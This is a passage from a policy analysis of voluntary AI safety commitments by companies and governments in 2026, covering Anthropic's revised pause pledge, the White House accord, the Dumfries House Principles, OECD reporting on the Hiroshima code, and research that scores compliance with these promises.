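A company can also change a promise without asking anyone. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a new version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The news site Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

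The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone achieves little, because its rivals carry on and the most advanced models then come from less careful companies. But leading developers are usually close to each other in capability, so Anthropic has made an exception for the situation it is most likely to be in. A company that is far ahead can also promise a pause most easily, because it can stop for a few months and still lead.

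The revised policy is hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, because the promise not to develop an intolerably dangerous model has no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let it define what is intolerable. The host governments gave neither themselves nor anyone else the power to rule on a breach, and the other signatories have little reason to complain about a company that relaxed a rule they might want to relax themselves.

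Companies have a practical reason to want an agreement among states. If every leading developer had to stop at the same threshold, none would fall behind the others by stopping. One company's promise cannot provide that assurance because it does not bind competitors.

### A lunch, an accord and a set of principles

Company leaders took part in three prominent events in 2026, and accepted quite different things at each.

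About a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a conversation over lunch at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and President Trump brought his treasury, commerce and foreign policy chiefs. The Next Web reported that the executives came from the three leading American laboratories, from Mistral, Cohere, Salesforce and Meta, and from smaller companies in Italy, India and Japan. France wanted the discussion to look global. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented.

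At the lunch, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a coalition led by the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a broader international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. Both proposals would shape the rules for the proposers' own companies. No company promised anything and no leader accepted a plan, so there are no commitments to check.

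The one-page White House accord of 29 September contains promises. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

Each company is to set up four layers of control. First, it monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure problems are fixed. Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee.

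Financial auditors, however, work to accounting standards that apply to every company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the White House accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Until then, one evaluator might spend a month attacking a model while another spends a week reading a different company's own test reports, and both companies could report that they had passed. The evaluators' findings also go to the board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them.

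Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House has since set deadlines. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, companies should have the internal teams and outside evaluators that will check their controls in place by 31 December 2026, and the controls themselves, along with board committees, by 31 January 2027. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

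King Charles's Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are the least specific of the new texts. The ten principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly. They also recognise "potential existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) and call for humans always to remain in control, as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported.

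News reports differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that leading companies had "agreed" the principles, while The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) used the more cautious phrase "developed with".

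The companies helped to write the Dumfries House Principles on AI and supported them in public, but there is no good evidence that they signed them. The best source on this is the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks and published the principles. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the companies as contributors and names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but it does not list any signatories or mention a signing. It quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, as saying that the company welcomes the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them.

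If British officials cite the principles in the G20, they can fairly tell other governments that the leading developers helped to draft a text on human control, but not that those developers have committed to it.

| | Évian lunch, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' role | Guests | Signatories | Contributors |
| Who took part | About a dozen executives | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | The same companies except Meta and xAI, plus Microsoft, Amazon and others |
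| What they accepted | Nothing | Four layers of control | Ten principles, apparently unsigned |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December and 31 January | None announced |
| Outside check | None | An auditor or evaluator for each company | None announced |

### Who writes the rules

Campaigners object that the companies are writing rules for themselves without the people affected. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The gap in access has not obviously narrowed. In September 2026, Huang spoke to G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, met the king at Dumfries House and signed the accord at the White House. Probably no union leader or campaigner had the same access that month.

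A developer has an interest in defining risk so that its own products count as safe. It may prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about copyright or working conditions, or favor thresholds so high that no current model reaches them. When companies and officials draft in private, outsiders can't tell which proposals they dropped.

Accounts of the Dumfries House talks differ on who attended the September meeting. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, reports that civil society and government were there along with the technology sector. The Ditchley Foundation describes the same meeting as one of "leading voices from the artificial intelligence sector", and mentions academics, charities and officials only among the guests at the December reception. Some people from outside the industry clearly contributed, but the later discussions were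 confidential, so it is impossible to say how much they changed.

Civil society has had more access at the UN, whose Geneva dialogue gave campaigners, researchers and companies a plenary session alongside governments. But the dialogue could not require developers to do anything, so companies had less at stake there than in talks where campaigners had less access.

The companies reply that they understand the systems best and that rules written without them may be impossible to follow. A regulator who has never trained a large model could easily demand a test that does not exist. They also say they are not asking to avoid oversight, and both Altman and Amodei have called for outsiders to assess the risks of advanced models. Osborne said those who build the technology had a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress".

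Their expertise is a good reason to consult them about which tests are feasible, but it does not qualify them to decide how much risk the public should accept. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but said that putting them into practice meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Governments would have to decide who is accountable, and victims of a failure have at least as much interest in that decision as developers do. A large company may also support legislation out of self-interest, since it can pay for audits more easily than a new competitor can.

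### How companies report on the Hiroshima code

The G7 chose to follow up on the Hiroshima code through reporting. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries in 2024 and launched the final version in February 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can fill it in, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Participants are expected to update their answers each year.

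The questionnaire has about 40 questions in seven sections, which follow the code fairly closely. They cover finding risks, managing them and protecting systems from intruders, public reporting, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work that benefits society. One question is about how an organisation defines and classifies risks, including "unreasonable risks". The G7 left that term undefined in the code, so each company at least has to explain how it interprets it.

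Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. The OECD analysed their answers in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025) and found that larger technology companies tended to report more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. These companies may do more, or they may have more staff to write about what they do. Readers cannot tell which, because the OECD does not inspect laboratories, repeat tests or ask for the records behind the answers.

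Publication still has some value, because an employee or a leak could expose a company that claims to have run a test it never ran, and journalists can compare a company's answers from year to year. But a company can stay away if its answers would embarrass it, and most of the world's AI developers have not taken part. G7 leaders did not mention the questionnaire at Évian, a month after the framework's May 2026 update, which may give companies less reason to spend weeks on it.

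The OECD publishes what companies report under its framework, but nobody checks the reports. Under the White House accord, somebody is supposed to check, but the findings stay inside the company. The independent checks that Britain proposes for the Manchester Compact would need to solve both problems, for example by letting outside experts see the evidence and publish at least a summary of their findings.

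### Scoring the companies

Researchers have tried to check some of these promises themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues studied the eight promises that American companies first made in July 2023, which the G7 probably drew on for its code. They turned the promises into criteria and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent.

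The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A company with excellent security would still score zero if it published nothing about it, and it may have a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description could help a thief. The scores therefore measure how much an outsider can confirm, which may be more or less than what the companies do. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

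In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would score 52 per cent, so companies could improve a lot without devising new practices. Most had not stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard to tell whether a model poses more risk than they accept.

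| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Seoul signatories publish a framework? | METR's list, December 2025 | 12 of 20 |
| How good are the frameworks? | 65 criteria from other industries | 8 to 35 per cent |
| Did companies disclose conduct that matches their White House promises? | Criteria drawn from eight commitments | 53 per cent on average |

A company can therefore keep the Seoul promise by publishing a poor framework. The companies would dispute some of the criteria, and a method designed for nuclear plants or aircraft may not suit software that changes every few months. But the scores are low even when the standard is what competitors have already written down.

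None of these studies alone can show that a promise caused a company's conduct. OpenAI may score well because it promised to test its models, or because it was already testing them and found the promise easy to make. Companies that expect to comply are also more willing to sign, so comparing signatories with other companies would exaggerate the effect of signing. The burst of frameworks before the Paris summit is better evidence because the companies' conduct changed near a date they had agreed in advance.

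### Scoring the governments

Researchers have tracked governments' summit promises for longer than companies'. The G7 and G20 Research Groups, based at the University of Toronto, select some of the commitments made at each summit and check what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and +1 becomes 100.

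Measured compliance with summit promises has averaged about 70 per cent in the G20 and somewhat more in the G7. Those figures look high for promises that nobody can enforce, partly because a member that only makes a start earns half marks. Suppose that 12 of 20 members fully keep a promise on AI testing, six make a start and two ignore it. The average score is 75 per cent. It would be the same whether the two that ignored the promise were countries with little AI development or the United States and China, where the promise matters most.

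The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a different method and found a much lower figure. Their *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992) measured how far governments achieved what they had promised at early G7 summits on subjects such as growth, inflation and energy, and gave a score of about 32 per cent. The two results cover different periods and subjects, so they do not contradict each other. But the Toronto researchers would count a government's announcement of a plan to reduce inflation as action, even if prices then rose faster. An AI code would have the same problem, because new testing institutes are easy to count but their number doesn't show whether models have become safer, which is the code's purpose.

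High compliance may also mean that leaders promised what they already intended to do, as Downs and colleagues suspected of treaties. A government that has already budgeted for a testing institute and then promises one at the summit will be rated fully compliant a year later. To find out whether a promise made a difference, researchers need to know what each government had planned beforehand.

G20 members could, with little effort, make it easier to tell what the compact changed. Before the Manchester summit, each could publish a short list of the tests, laws and budgets it already had or had approved, and a year later others could count only what had been added. Even then, a new law might result more from an accident or an election than from the compact. But a government that listed nothing in 2027 and still had nothing in 2028 would struggle to claim it had complied.
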